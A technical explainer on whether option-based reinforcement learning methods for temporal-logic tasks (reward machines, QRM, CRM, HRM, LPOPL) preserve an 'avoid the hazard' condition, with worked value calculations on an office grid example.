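# Do subpolicies keep the "avoid the hazard" condition when a temporal-logic task is split into options?

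## What is a self-loop guard, and how can a subpolicy lose it?

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At every time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and training looks for the policy that brings in the most reward. Later rewards usually count for less. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

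r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.729 if it arrives on the fourth step and 0.478 if it arrives on the eighth (author's own arithmetic). A discounting agent is in a hurry, in other words, and a good deal of the trouble with hazards comes from that.

Some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current step. For example, whether an agent has managed to "fetch a coffee, take it to the office, and break nothing on the way" depends on its whole history. Researchers write such tasks in temporal logic and compile the formula into a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress. They then often split the task into separate policies, such as one to fetch the coffee and another to reach the office. Splitting can speed up learning, and the policies can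 be reused in other tasks. But "break nothing on the way" applies throughout the task, so each policy needs its own copy of that condition, and not every method provides one.

### Events, labels and formulas

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office building laid out as a grid. The agent moves in the four compass directions. It picks up coffee or mail by stepping on the right cell, delivers them by stepping on the office cell, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. Four more cells carry the letters A to D, which makes eight events in total. A labelling function turns each step into a label, the set of events that are true at that step. The label is usually the empty set, but it can be {coffee} or {decoration}, for example. The logic and the automaton use only these labels, not walls or distances.

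Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). This section uses two of them, "until" and "eventually". *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) defines "φ until ψ" to hold at time i if ψ holds at some time j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j. "Eventually ψ" is the special case in which φ is always true, so there is no condition on the steps before ψ holds.

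This gives a compact way to forbid something for the duration of a subtask: "no decoration until coffee". There is a small hole in it. Because φ need not hold at time j itself, a step on which the agent picks up the coffee and breaks a decoration at the same moment still satisfies the formula. In an experiment where the agent had to be in a shelter at night, Toro Icarte and colleagues closed the hole by repeating the condition on the right-hand side of the "until". The coffee task, written the same way, is

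¬decoration until (coffee ∧ (¬decoration until (office ∧ ¬decoration))).

The inner "until" already covers the step on which the agent gets the coffee, so only the last step needs the repetition. Nested formulas like this are still standard tests. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) includes one in a Minecraft-like world, where the agent must avoid lava while reaching an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order.

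### The coffee task as an automaton

Translating a formula into an automaton is mechanical. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, then attach rewards to its edges. This makes it a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads labels and outputs rewards. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though they note that the available tools work well in practice. The automaton for the coffee task is tiny. Each edge carries a guard, a Boolean formula that determines which labels trigger the edge.

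| Automaton state | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| u0 (no coffee yet) | ¬coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u0 |
| u0 | coffee ∧ ¬decoration | u1 |
| u0 | decoration | sink |
| u1 (has coffee) | ¬office ∧ ¬decoration | u1 |
| u1 | office ∧ ¬decoration | done |
| u1 | decoration | sink |

The machine pays 1 on the edge into "done" and nothing anywhere else. The sink is the state from which the agent can no longer complete the task; in the version of Toro Icarte and colleagues the episode simply ends there, without reward. (Formula and automaton disagree on one kind of label, coffee and office both true in a single step, which this grid never produces.)

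The first and fourth rows are the self-loops, the edges from a state back to itself. The self-loop guard of u0 is "no coffee and no decoration". The automaton stays in u0 as long as the labels satisfy this guard, so picking up the mail or walking into the office without coffee doesn't change its state.

A guard is shorthand for many labels. Eight events give 256 possible labels. The self-loop guard of u0 covers 64 of them, the edge to u1 covers another 64, and the edge to the sink covers the remaining 128 (author's own count). *NeSyA* (2024), a paper on automata of this kind, notes that writing out every label separately can make the number of edges grow exponentially with the number of variables.

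The three counts add up to 256 for a reason. *On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (2020) calls an automaton deterministic if every label triggers at most one edge out of each state, and complete if every label triggers at least one. An automaton with both properties has exactly one edge for each label. So a label keeps the automaton where it is precisely when it triggers none of the exits, and the self-loop guard has to be the negation of all the exit guards together:

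self-loop guard = ¬(exit₁ ∨ exit₂ ∨ …)

For u0 this gives ¬((coffee ∧ ¬decoration) ∨ decoration). The part inside the outer brackets is equivalent to coffee ∨ decoration, so the whole formula simplifies to ¬coffee ∧ ¬decoration, as in the table. The derivation for u1 is the same, with office in place of coffee.

*Simulation Algorithms for Symbolic Automata (Technical Report)* (2018) uses the same negated disjunction to complete an automaton with missing edges, but sends the leftover labels to a new sink instead of back to the state they came from. The algebra alone therefore doesn't determine where the leftover labels lead. In the coffee task, they mean "stay and carry on" because that is part of what the task means.

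### Two jobs in one formula

The self-loop guard of u0 has two parts. One part, "no decoration", forbids the hazard. The other, "no coffee", only means that the agent has made no progress yet, and the agent is supposed to make it false as soon as it can.

Suppose a designer wants a subpolicy for fetching coffee and keeps only the edge that leads towards the goal, from u0 to u1. The labels that used to trigger the sink edge now need another transition. If they default to the self-loop, its guard becomes ¬(coffee ∧ ¬decoration), or equivalently "no coffee, or a decoration". A label with a broken decoration then satisfies the condition for staying in u0. If the designer shortens the goal to plain "coffee", as is natural, the self-loop guard becomes "no coffee" (author's own derivation). Either way, progress is still recorded but the prohibition is lost, which can happen without the designer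 intending it.

Keeping only the self-loop guard is not enough either. When it fails, the subpolicy has left u0, but we can't tell from that alone whether the agent got the coffee or broke the vase. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes each subpolicy by two formulas: the self-loop guard that must hold along the way, and the guard of the edge the subpolicy should trigger at the end.

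When an automaton has more than one way forward, an agent can also break a self-loop guard without hitting a hazard. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' second machine, the agent must deliver both coffee and mail, and may collect them in either order. For a subpolicy that targets coffee first, picking up the mail breaks the guard, but it leads to a different state from which the task is still possible. So not every label that diverts a subpolicy from its target edge is a hazard, and a method may treat the harmless labels like the harmful ones or distinguish between them.

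### From automaton to subpolicies

A single policy can also learn the whole task without splitting it, taking both the environment state and the automaton state as input and learning from the reward machine's own rewards. In the coffee task, stepping on a decoration ends the episode, so such a policy forfeits the final reward if it does so, and no guard can be lost.

Tasks are usually split into options. Sutton and colleagues define an option as a set of states where it may start, a policy, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their example is an option for opening a door. It may start where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it terminates when the door is open. A high-level policy picks an option, which runs until it terminates, and then picks the next.

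The definition of an option does not include a reward, so the designer chooses the reward that trains the option's policy. Two coffee options can therefore start in the same states and stop under the same conditions, even though one goes around decorations and the other goes through them.

### Where a subpolicy can carry the guard

A small layout makes the differences concrete. Let the coffee be four steps away in a straight line, with a decoration on the second step, or eight steps away by a detour that is clear. The subpolicy earns 1 on reaching the coffee, and γ is 0.9. If nothing else happens on the decoration, the straight line is worth 0.729 and the detour 0.478, and training will produce a subpolicy that breaks the decoration every time. (The figures for this layout are the author's own.)

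The mildest remedy is to end the subpolicy when it touches the decoration, without giving it the bonus of 1. The straight line is then worth 0, so the detour is better. The reward machine for the whole coffee task works this way and uses no negative rewards.

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty, giving the agent +1 when it has fulfilled the formula and −1 when it has made the formula impossible to fulfil. In the layout above, adding a penalty of 1 to termination lowers the value of the straight line from 0 to −0.9. The best route stays the same, since 0 was already worse than the detour's 0.478, but the penalty can change the choice when chance is involved. Suppose the decoration stands beside the corridor and the agent knocks it over only with some probability. With termination alone, the short way is the better choice as long as that probability is below about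 34 per cent; the penalty lowers this threshold to about 15 per cent. Where no coffee is within reach, termination alone leaves the subpolicy indifferent between breaking a decoration and wandering about, because both are worth 0. A subpolicy can therefore have the guard in its reward and still run into the hazard fairly often, because the reward only discourages hitting the hazard and does not rule it out.

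The guard can also be part of the success test. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) defines a reach-avoid task by a set of goal states and a set of unsafe states. A run succeeds if it reaches a goal state at some time T and every state from the start up to and including T is safe. Including T matters because "until" doesn't require the state at T to be safe. A planner that chooses between subpolicies by their success rates will then give the straight line a score of zero. But unless the training reward matches the test, the subpolicy will keep breaking decorations and failing the test.

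A method can also leave the subpolicy unchanged and restrict when it may run. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to collect an axe and to collect wood, and must then collect wood but not before it has the axe. The policy for the axe may well cross a cell with wood on the way. Their method compares the formulas attached to each subpolicy with the guards of the new task. It finds no subpolicy that is sure to avoid the wood, so the agent does not start. This filtering leaves the task undone even if a safe path exists.

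The guard can also be part of the policy's input, so that a single network can behave differently under different prohibitions. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes DeepLTL as feeding its policy a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. *PlatoLTL* (2026) includes in the "avoid" part every label that would move the automaton to a state other than the current one and the intended next one, which in the coffee-and-mail task would include the harmless mail. The input changes behaviour only if ignoring it during training reduced the policy's reward, so this place for the guard depends on one of the others, usually a penalty or a termination rule. Across the six methods in the benchmark suite *Jaxolotl* (2026), the policy's description of the task ranges from the syntax tree of the whole formula to a "proposition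 subgoal".

### What "dropped" means

A subpolicy has dropped the guard if all of the following are true. Touching the hazard neither changes its reward nor stops it, and the run still counts as a success if it reaches the target. The subpolicy remains eligible in states where the hazard is forbidden, and its input is the same as if the hazard did not exist.

One of the baselines that Toro Icarte and colleagues built for their 2018 comparison comes close to the pure case, with one option per event. The coffee option ends when "coffee" becomes true, and its policy earns reward for getting there, whether or not the agent crosses a decoration on the way. The high-level policy can take decorations into account, because it receives the updated formula and earns reward only for the task as a whole. But it only chooses among options and can't control the route an option takes. At best, it can first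 send the agent to another landmark from which the shortest way to the coffee happens to be clear.

For the same reason, a dropped guard can go unnoticed for a long time. If no decoration lies on the shortest path, subpolicies with and without the guard will take the same path and get the same score. Their behavior will differ only on a map where the hazard lies between the agent and its target.

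## What does a reward-machine subpolicy lose when it touches the hazard?

A reward machine keeps the "avoid the hazard" condition. Breaking a decoration moves the machine into a sink state where the agent can earn nothing more, so a subpolicy that breaks one forfeits the reward it was heading for. Whether that loss is enough to keep it away from decorations depends on the size of the reward and the length of the detour. Of the three learning methods that Toro Icarte and colleagues describe, QRM and CRM learn values for every automaton state, so they account for the whole remaining task. HRM instead trains one option per edge and rewards each option only up to the next change of automaton state.

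### QRM and CRM: a sink worth zero

All three methods can run on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step it moves the estimate some of the way towards a target:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (target − q(s, a))

target = r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, r the reward, α the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the episode ends on this step, the target is r alone.

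QRM, short for Q-learning for reward machines, comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps a separate value function q_u for each automaton state u, and the target for q_u(s, a) is

δ_r(u)(s, a, s′) + γ · max q_u′(s′, a′), where u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)).

L is the labelling function, δ_u gives the next automaton state u′, and δ_r gives the reward. The subscript u′ matters because it makes the target use the values of the next automaton state. When the agent picks up the coffee in u0, the target for q_u0 uses the values of u1, so the policy for fetching coffee also learns how good the coffee's location is as a starting point for the rest of the task. When the agent breaks a decoration, the target uses the values of the sink.

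In the 2018 machine, the sink is an ordinary automaton state with a self-loop that gives a reward of 0 on every label. QRM learns a value function for it, as for any other state, and the entries converge to 0. The later paper makes the sink terminal, which ends the episode and sets the target to 0 immediately, but the result is the same in the long run.

The two machines also differ in how they handle the hole in "until" from the previous section. In the 2018 machine, the edge into the successful state had the guard "office" alone, so a step that both reached the office and broke a decoration would have earned the reward of 1. The later machine requires "office ∧ ¬decoration". The old guard did no harm on the office grid, where each marked cell produces one event, but it would on a map with a vase in the office doorway.

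CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) uses one value function q(s, u, a) for all automaton states. After each real step from s to s′, it works out what would have happened in every automaton state ū, had the automaton been there, and hands the learner one experience for each:

⟨s, ū, a, δ_r(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δ_u(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩

CRM and QRM make exactly the same updates when they use tables. They differ with neural networks, because QRM needs a network for each automaton state while CRM trains a single network that takes the automaton state as input.

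Toro Icarte and colleagues explain the benefit of CRM with an agent that wanders into the office before it has any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning learns only that the office is a poor place to look for coffee, whereas CRM also learns how to reach the office later. CRM reuses experience with hazards in the same way. The coffee task forbids breaking decorations in both u0 and u1, so when the agent breaks one on the way to the coffee, CRM also lowers the value of that move for an agent already carrying coffee.

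The agent still has to break decorations before it learns to avoid them. In the tabular experiments, every value started at 2, which is more than the coffee task can ever return, and the learning rate α was 0.5. The value of a move onto a decoration therefore drops from 2 to 1 the first time, then to 0.5 and 0.25 (this report's calculation). The high starting value encourages the agent to try new moves, including those onto decorations. This is acceptable in simulation but less acceptable where the agent could break real objects.

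In the 2018 supplement, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular QRM converges to an optimal policy. They show that each QRM update is an ordinary Q-learning update on a larger environment, whose states pair an environment state with an automaton state. Q-learning converges there as long as the agent keeps trying every action. The same argument applies to CRM because the automaton doesn't affect how the environment moves, so the invented experiences occur with the right probabilities. But an optimal policy here is one that maximizes expected discounted reward, which may not minimize the chance of breaking something.

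### HRM: a bonus for the right exit

HRM makes an option for each pair of automaton states joined by an edge. The option ⟨u, u_t⟩ may start anywhere in the environment as long as the automaton is in u, and its job is to move the automaton to u_t. Equation 5 of Toro Icarte and colleagues gives the probability that it stops:

β(s′, u′) = 1 if u′ ≠ u or s′ is terminal, and 0 otherwise.

This turns the self-loop guard of u into a stopping rule. The option runs while the labels satisfy the guard and stops at the first label that doesn't, whether the agent has just picked up the coffee or broken a vase.

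The reward must differ between those two. At every step, the option receives the reward machine's own reward, δ_r. It also receives a bonus r⁺ on a step that takes the automaton from u to u_t, and a penalty r⁻ on a step that takes it from u to any other state. This follows the prose description of the reward, but the printed formula, equation 6, differs in a way that matters, as shown below.

In the tabular experiments, the bonus r⁺ was 1 and the penalty r⁻ was 0, so the agents never received a penalty even though the design included one. A coffee option that broke a decoration only stopped and missed its bonus.

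An HRM option loses more by touching the hazard than an agent trained with QRM or CRM would at the same spot. Suppose the coffee is four steps away and the office another ten beyond it. The coffee task's single reward arrives on the fourteenth step, so an agent trained with CRM loses 0.254 by breaking a decoration now. The HRM option loses 0.729, because its bonus arrives on the fourth step. Both losses shrink quickly with distance. A bonus 20 steps away is worth 0.135, and one 50 steps away is worth 0.006 (author's own arithmetic throughout, with γ = 0.9). A table can distinguish 0.006 from 0, but a neural network that estimates values with some error may not, which would leave the option little reason to avoid the hazard.

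A high-level policy chooses among the options that start in the current automaton state, and it learns only from the reward machine's rewards, not from r⁺ or r⁻. For a coffee-and-mail task with no hazards, the full method creates nine options: five that lead from one state to another and four that stay in the same state. Toro Icarte and colleagues left out those four because no optimal high-level policy needed them in their environments. They also learned no options leading to "bad" terminal states, such as the one for a broken decoration.

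It is sensible to leave out options aimed at the sink, because such an option would earn its bonus by walking to the nearest decoration and breaking it. The high-level policy would learn to avoid that option, but with a 10 per cent rate of random exploration and three options in u0, it would still pick the option about once in 30 choices (author's own estimate).

In the coffee task, this pruning leaves one option in each of u0 and u1, so the high-level policy has no decision to make. Only the option's own training can keep the agent off the decorations.

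### Mail counts as a wrong exit too

The office world's hardest task requires getting both coffee and mail, in either order, without breaking a decoration. For the option that fetches coffee first, picking up the mail and breaking a decoration are both wrong exits. Either one ends the option and gives r⁻ instead of r⁺. So if the mail lies on the straight four-step path to the coffee, and a clear detour takes eight steps, training produces an option that takes the detour. The detour has a value of 0.478, compared with 0 for the straight path. A cell with mail and a cell with a vase would have the same value for this option.

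CRM correctly distinguishes mail from decorations. Mail leads to an automaton state with a positive value, because the agent can still finish from there, while a decoration leads to a sink worth 0. In HRM, the high-level policy can often compensate for the option's mistake by choosing the mail option first, but it can't change what the coffee option does once it is running. Increasing r⁻ to protect the decorations also increases the penalty for picking up mail by the same amount. It would be better to put the penalty in the reward machine itself, on the edges into the sink. Since δ_r is part of every option's reward, the options would then be penalized for hitting decorations but not for picking up mail (author's own suggestion).

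HRM also needs separate terminal states for success and failure. A reward machine can have a single terminal state that gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office and 0 when it breaks a decoration, because the reward can depend on the label. This makes no difference to CRM, but HRM identifies an option by its two automaton states, so "deliver the coffee" and "break a decoration" become the same option, and both receive the bonus. With a bonus of r⁺ = 1, the delivery is worth 2 and the breakage 1 before discounting, so the option will head for a decoration that is at least seven steps nearer than the office (author's own derivation). A programmer might well merge the two states without noticing the problem, since both events end the episode.

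### How much risk a shorter route is worth

So far the options have known for certain what a route would do. With some chance involved, forfeiting the reward is a weaker deterrent, as the previous section showed. Suppose the coffee is six steps away along a corridor with a wobbly vase, which the agent knocks over with a probability of 10 per cent on the third step. The only other route is perfectly safe and takes ten steps. (All numbers for these routes are the author's own.) With r⁺ = 1, r⁻ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the values are

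risky route: 0.9 · 0.9⁵ = 0.531

safe route: 0.9⁹ = 0.387

The first 0.9 in the upper line is the chance of getting past the vase, and the other 0.9s are the discount factor. The risky route has a clearly higher expected return, so training that works as intended will produce an option that breaks the vase in one run out of ten.

How far could the risk rise before the safe route became the better one? If the risky route has length n, saves d steps and touches the hazard with probability p, it wins when

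(1 − p) · γⁿ⁻¹ > γⁿ⁺ᵈ⁻¹, which simplifies to p < 1 − γᵈ.

Neither the size of the bonus nor the position of the vase appears in the result. Here d is 4, as it was in the previous section's layout, so the limit is again 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the agent much more careful:

| Steps saved | Risk accepted at γ = 0.9 | Risk accepted at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
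| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% |

People usually choose γ to make learning fast and stable, but in a task like this their choice also sets how many vases they let the agent touch.

QRM and CRM make the same trade-off. If both routes end at the same coffee, the rest of the task multiplies both values by the same factor, so the limit stays at 34 per cent. The weakness therefore comes from the discounted reward rather than from splitting the task into options, and a single policy for the whole task has it too.

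For this reason, a claim in *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan's slides on reward machines, needs a qualification. The slides state that when a machine rewards completion of a task written in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs, any optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the formula if that is possible at all. This holds if every action has only one possible outcome, because a policy that violates the formula is then worth 0 and one that satisfies it is worth more. It also holds without discounting, when the value of a policy is its probability of success. It fails in the corridor with γ = 0.9, where some policy never breaks the vase but the optimal policy can break it.

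A large enough penalty can change which route the subpolicy chooses. Touching the hazard on the third step lowers the return by 0.9² · |r⁻|, or 0.81 · |r⁻|, and it happens in a tenth of all runs, so the risky route is worth 0.531 − 0.081 · |r⁻|. This falls below the safe route's value of 0.387 once the penalty exceeds about 1.78, which is more than the bonus for success. The option for the last stage of the coffee task needs a penalty twice as large, about 3.56, because it collects the machine's reward of 1 on top of its bonus of 1.

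The rarer the accident, the larger the penalty has to be. A penalty of about 0.52 is enough at a risk of 20 per cent, but at 1 per cent the designer needs 24.3. Setting r⁻ very low causes a problem when the safe route is blocked and the only way to the coffee is a corridor with a 10 per cent risk. Once the penalty exceeds about 6.56, taking that corridor has negative value, so wandering forever, which is worth 0, is the better policy. A penalty of 25 would keep the option out of a 1 per cent risk where it has an alternative, but would also stop it from fetching coffee where the only way there carries a 10 per cent risk.

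No single value of r⁻ works in both situations. The right behaviour depends on how bad a broken vase is compared with a missing coffee, which the formula "no decoration until coffee" doesn't specify. The designer adds that comparison by choosing r⁻.

### When every step has a cost

A value of 0 deters the agent from touching the hazard only if carrying on is worth more than 0. Designers often give a small negative reward at each step to discourage dawdling, and carrying on may then be worth 0 or less.

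Let the reward machine charge 0.1 on every step, including the last. The option still earns its bonus of 1 at the target, r⁻ is still 0, and the target is nine steps away. A decoration stands one step away. (The arithmetic is again the author's own.)

walk to the target: 0.9⁸ − 0.1 · (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁸) = 0.430 − 0.613 = −0.182

break the decoration: −0.1

Breaking the decoration is better because it ends the option, which stops the penalties. Unlike the corridor example, this one involves no gamble. The option will break the decoration every time, even with a clear path to the coffee.

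The option starts to prefer the hazard once the target is nine steps away. At eight steps, the target is worth −0.091, slightly more than touching the hazard. An option trained on a small map can therefore avoid the hazard there but touch it on a larger one.

A penalty of just over 0.082 is enough to restore the right order here, as is raising the bonus to 1.2. A designer can't assume that the sink is a bad outcome just because the episode ends there. Ending the episode avoids further step costs, which would give an agent that wandered forever a value of −1.

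QRM and CRM face the same problem, because their sink is worth 0 as well. If the machine pays 1 for the delivery and nothing for the coffee, an agent in u0 has even further to go before it earns anything. Costs of this kind are not exotic. Toro Icarte and colleagues use one themselves for a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, which pays on every step for the force it applies to its joints. The running tasks contain no hazard, so nothing went wrong there. (A hazard that costs reward without moving the automaton is another matter, since touching it doesn't end anything.)

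### Equation 6 and the released code

As printed, equation 6 creates such a per-step penalty by itself. It adds r⁻ whenever the option's target is a state other than u and the step does not lead to that target. This includes steps on which the automaton stays in u, so the equation, read literally, adds r⁻ on every step before the option succeeds. The text below the equation, however, applies r⁻ only when a step takes the automaton from u to a state that is neither u nor the target.

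The equation and the prose also differ on options for staying in u. The printed formula gives these options only the machine's own reward, so they are not penalized for leaving u. According to the prose, they should be, because leaving takes the automaton to a state that is neither u nor the target.

In the released code (*rm_environment.py*), the bonus is called r_max and the penalty r_min. A step earns r_max if it reaches a target other than u. Otherwise, it earns r_min if the option has ended. If the automaton is still in u after a step, that step normally earns neither, while a staying option that leaves u gets the penalty. Both behaviors match the written description.

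| What the step does | Prose | Equation 6 as printed | Released code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option reaches its target state | r⁺ | r⁺ | r⁺ |
| The automaton stays in u, target elsewhere | nothing | r⁻ | nothing |
| The automaton enters the sink or another wrong state | r⁻ | r⁻ | r⁻ |
| An option for staying in u leaves it | r⁻ | nothing | r⁻ |

The code also treats the option as failed and gives it r_min if the environment ends the episode while the automaton is still in u. The paper's text doesn't describe this case.

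When r⁻ = 0, all the versions are the same, so the tabular results don't depend on which of them is right. But if someone implements HRM from the printed equation and then adds a penalty to protect the decorations, the penalty can have the opposite effect. In the corridor with r⁻ = −2, the risky route is worth 0.369 and the safe one 0.387 under the prose description, so the safe route is better, as intended. Under the printed equation, the risky route is worth −7.38 and the safe one −11.86, because the safe route is longer and incurs the penalty more often. A run that breaks the vase on the third step returns −5.42, while one that reaches the coffee on the sixth returns −7.60 (author's own calculation). Breaking the vase therefore scores higher than reaching the coffee, and a larger penalty widens the gap.

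The mistake about staying options has less drastic effects but removes the guard more completely. In u0 of the coffee task, the machine gives no reward on any edge. An option for staying in u0, trained with the printed equation, therefore earns 0 whether it stands still, picks up the coffee or breaks a decoration, although it does stop when it leaves u0. If each step also gives a reward of −0.1, the option does better by leaving at once through the nearest exit, even if that means breaking a decoration, because staying forever is worth −1. The code's version would need a penalty above 0.9 to prevent that.

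Toro Icarte and colleagues did not need staying options because waiting was never useful in their environments. Waiting would be useful if, for example, the agent had to let somebody carrying a vase down the corridor pass.

### The office-world results

The experiments, which appeared in a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022, used the office grid with four tasks:

- deliver coffee to the office
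- deliver mail to the office
- patrol locations A, B, C and D
- deliver both coffee and mail to the office

All four tasks forbid breaking decorations. The agents switched to the next task after every episode, used a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and explored at random on 10 per cent of choices. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran 60 independent trials and reported the median reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1.

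CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally, far ahead of plain Q-learning on pairs of environment and automaton states. HRM improved even faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. In 60 further trials on the coffee-and-mail task alone, HRM again started faster than CRM without reward shaping, and CRM again overtook it. (Adding reward shaping to HRM made its results worse, for reasons the researchers were unable to establish.)

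They attribute HRM's shortfall to short-sighted options. The grid has several coffee stations, and the coffee option earns its bonus at any of them. With discounting, it learns to go to the nearest one, even if another is closer to the office and would make the whole trip shorter. The high-level policy can't correct this, because "go to the other coffee station" isn't one of its options. HRM can therefore settle on a worse policy than CRM, even with exact tables and unlimited training. CRM takes the walk to the office into account when choosing where to get the coffee.

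That explanation concerns wasted steps, not broken decorations, and the published score can't separate the two. Average reward per step falls both when an agent takes a long route and earns its 1 late, and when it breaks a decoration and earns nothing in that episode. The explanation is still plausible, because with r⁻ = 0 an option that has learned a clear path gains nothing by crossing a decoration, provided its actions always move it in the chosen direction. If so, the office world tests only the easy case, in which losing the bonus is enough to make the option avoid decorations. It provides little evidence about how HRM behaves when an agent can only reduce its probability of touching a hazard.

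A second environment, the water world, comes closer to that. The agent is a ball in a box where coloured balls drift and bounce off the walls. In two of the ten tasks, the agent must touch three colours in a fixed order and fails if it touches any other colour, so it faces many moving hazards. On one of these tasks, red then green then blue, CRM again reached better policies than HRM over ten random maps with two trials each. The score was again reward per step, with no separate count of wrong touches.

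The short-sightedness is clearest in the HalfCheetah task, where a robot runs back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With CRM, the robot learned to brake before each point so it could turn quickly, and it completed about nine laps. With HRM, it ran at full speed until it reached the point, overshot by a few steps, and completed about six. If there had been a vase just behind the turning point, the option that caused the overshoot would already have received its bonus, and the next option would have started with the robot moving too fast to stop.

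In the office environment too, a short-sighted option can lead the agent into risk. Suppose, in a layout invented for this report, that coffee station A is four steps away and station B is six. A safe path of five steps leads from B to the office. From A, there is a safe path of twelve steps and a path of six steps with a 30 per cent chance of breaking a vase. The HRM coffee option goes to A because the discounted reward for reaching coffee is 0.9³ there and only 0.9⁵ at B. The office option then takes the risky path, since saving six steps justifies any risk below 47 per cent. The agent therefore breaks a vase in three runs out of ten, and the overall value is 0.271. CRM sends the agent to B and along the safe path, for an overall value of 0.349.

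A larger r⁻ doesn't solve this. It can make the office option take the twelve-step path, which saves the vase but lowers the value of the whole trip to 0.206. The coffee option never touched a hazard, so the penalty doesn't affect it, and it will keep choosing station A.

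## What happens when an option is trained only to reach one event?

An option trained only to reach the coffee earns its reward there even if the agent stepped on a decoration along the way, so only the high-level policy is left to deal with decorations. HRM instead ties each option to an edge of the automaton, so a coffee option that breaks a decoration ends without its bonus.

In their 2018 paper on LTL tasks, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared options of this kind with their own method, LPOPL (LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning). LPOPL keeps the guard by rewriting the task formula after every step, without building an automaton in advance.

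### Rewriting the formula

LTL progression takes a formula and the label of the current step, and returns what remains to be done. A single event, such as "coffee", becomes "true" if the label contains it and "false" if it doesn't. For "not", "and" and "or", progression simply applies to each part. The rule for "until" does most of the work:

prog(σ, φ until ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ until ψ))

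Here σ is the label. Either the agent satisfies ψ starting from this step, or φ holds now and the whole "until" formula must hold from the next step.

Take the coffee task, written without the repeated condition on the last step:

F₀ = ¬decoration until (coffee ∧ F₁)

F₁ = ¬decoration until office

Suppose first that nothing happens, so the label is empty. "Coffee" becomes false, which makes the whole bracket "coffee ∧ F₁" false, and "¬decoration" becomes true:

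F₀ → false ∨ (true ∧ F₀) = F₀

The formula comes back unchanged. This is the self-loop of the automaton state u0.

Now suppose that the agent picks up the coffee. "Coffee" becomes true. F₁ sits inside the same bracket, so it progresses too, and comes back as F₁ because the agent has neither reached the office nor broken anything:

F₀ → F₁ ∨ (true ∧ F₀) = F₁ ∨ F₀

This simplifies to F₁, which still contains the prohibition. In a run that satisfies F₀, the agent breaks nothing before it has the coffee or between the coffee and the office. The run therefore also satisfies "no decoration until office", so the second half of the disjunction is redundant.

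If the agent breaks a decoration instead, both halves fail:

F₀ → false ∨ (false ∧ F₀) = false

These three results correspond to the three edges out of u0: the self-loop, the edge to u1 and the edge to the sink. The derivations are this report's own, but the rule comes from the paper and follows earlier work by Bacchus and Kabanza. A run satisfies a formula exactly when the run from the next step on satisfies the progressed formula, so the agent can forget the original task and work only on the progressed formula.

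The hole in "until" survives the rewriting: a step that both reaches the office and breaks a decoration turns F₁ into "true".

### LPOPL: a subpolicy for each remaining formula

Before training, LPOPL lists every formula it might need. It progresses each task through every possible label, adds any new formula other than "true" and "false" to the list, and repeats this until no new formulas appear. The coffee task produces only F₀ and F₁.

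LPOPL learns a separate value function Q_ψ for each formula ψ on the list. After every step it updates all of them, whichever task the agent was working on, towards

target = r + γ · max Q_ψ′(s′, a′), where ψ′ = prog(L(s′), ψ).

The reward r is 1 if ψ′ is "true" and 0 otherwise. If ψ′ is "true" or "false", nothing is left to do, so the target is r alone. Breaking a decoration turns both F₀ and F₁ into "false", so the target for that step is 0 in both value functions. The subpolicy loses any reward it could still have earned, as it would under QRM, but receives no additional penalty, so it will also accept some risk of breakage for a shorter route.

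Suppose LPOPL also learns a second task, "eventually coffee", which has no prohibition. The coffee is four steps away, there is a decoration on the second step, and γ is 0.9. When the agent steps on the decoration, the guard sets the target for F₀ to 0. The target for "eventually coffee" at the same step is 0.81 once the values have settled, because the coffee is now only two steps away (author's own arithmetic).

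LPOPL also shares subpolicies between tasks, but only where the remaining formulas are the same. "Deliver coffee" and "deliver mail", both with decorations forbidden, leave F₁ after the pick-up, so the two tasks need three subpolicies instead of four. A task that tolerated broken decorations would leave "eventually office", which LPOPL would learn separately. The prohibition is part of the formula that identifies the subpolicy, and so it can't go missing when a second task uses that subpolicy. (LTL-Transfer, which builds on LPOPL, goes further and reuses subpolicies for tasks they weren't trained on.)

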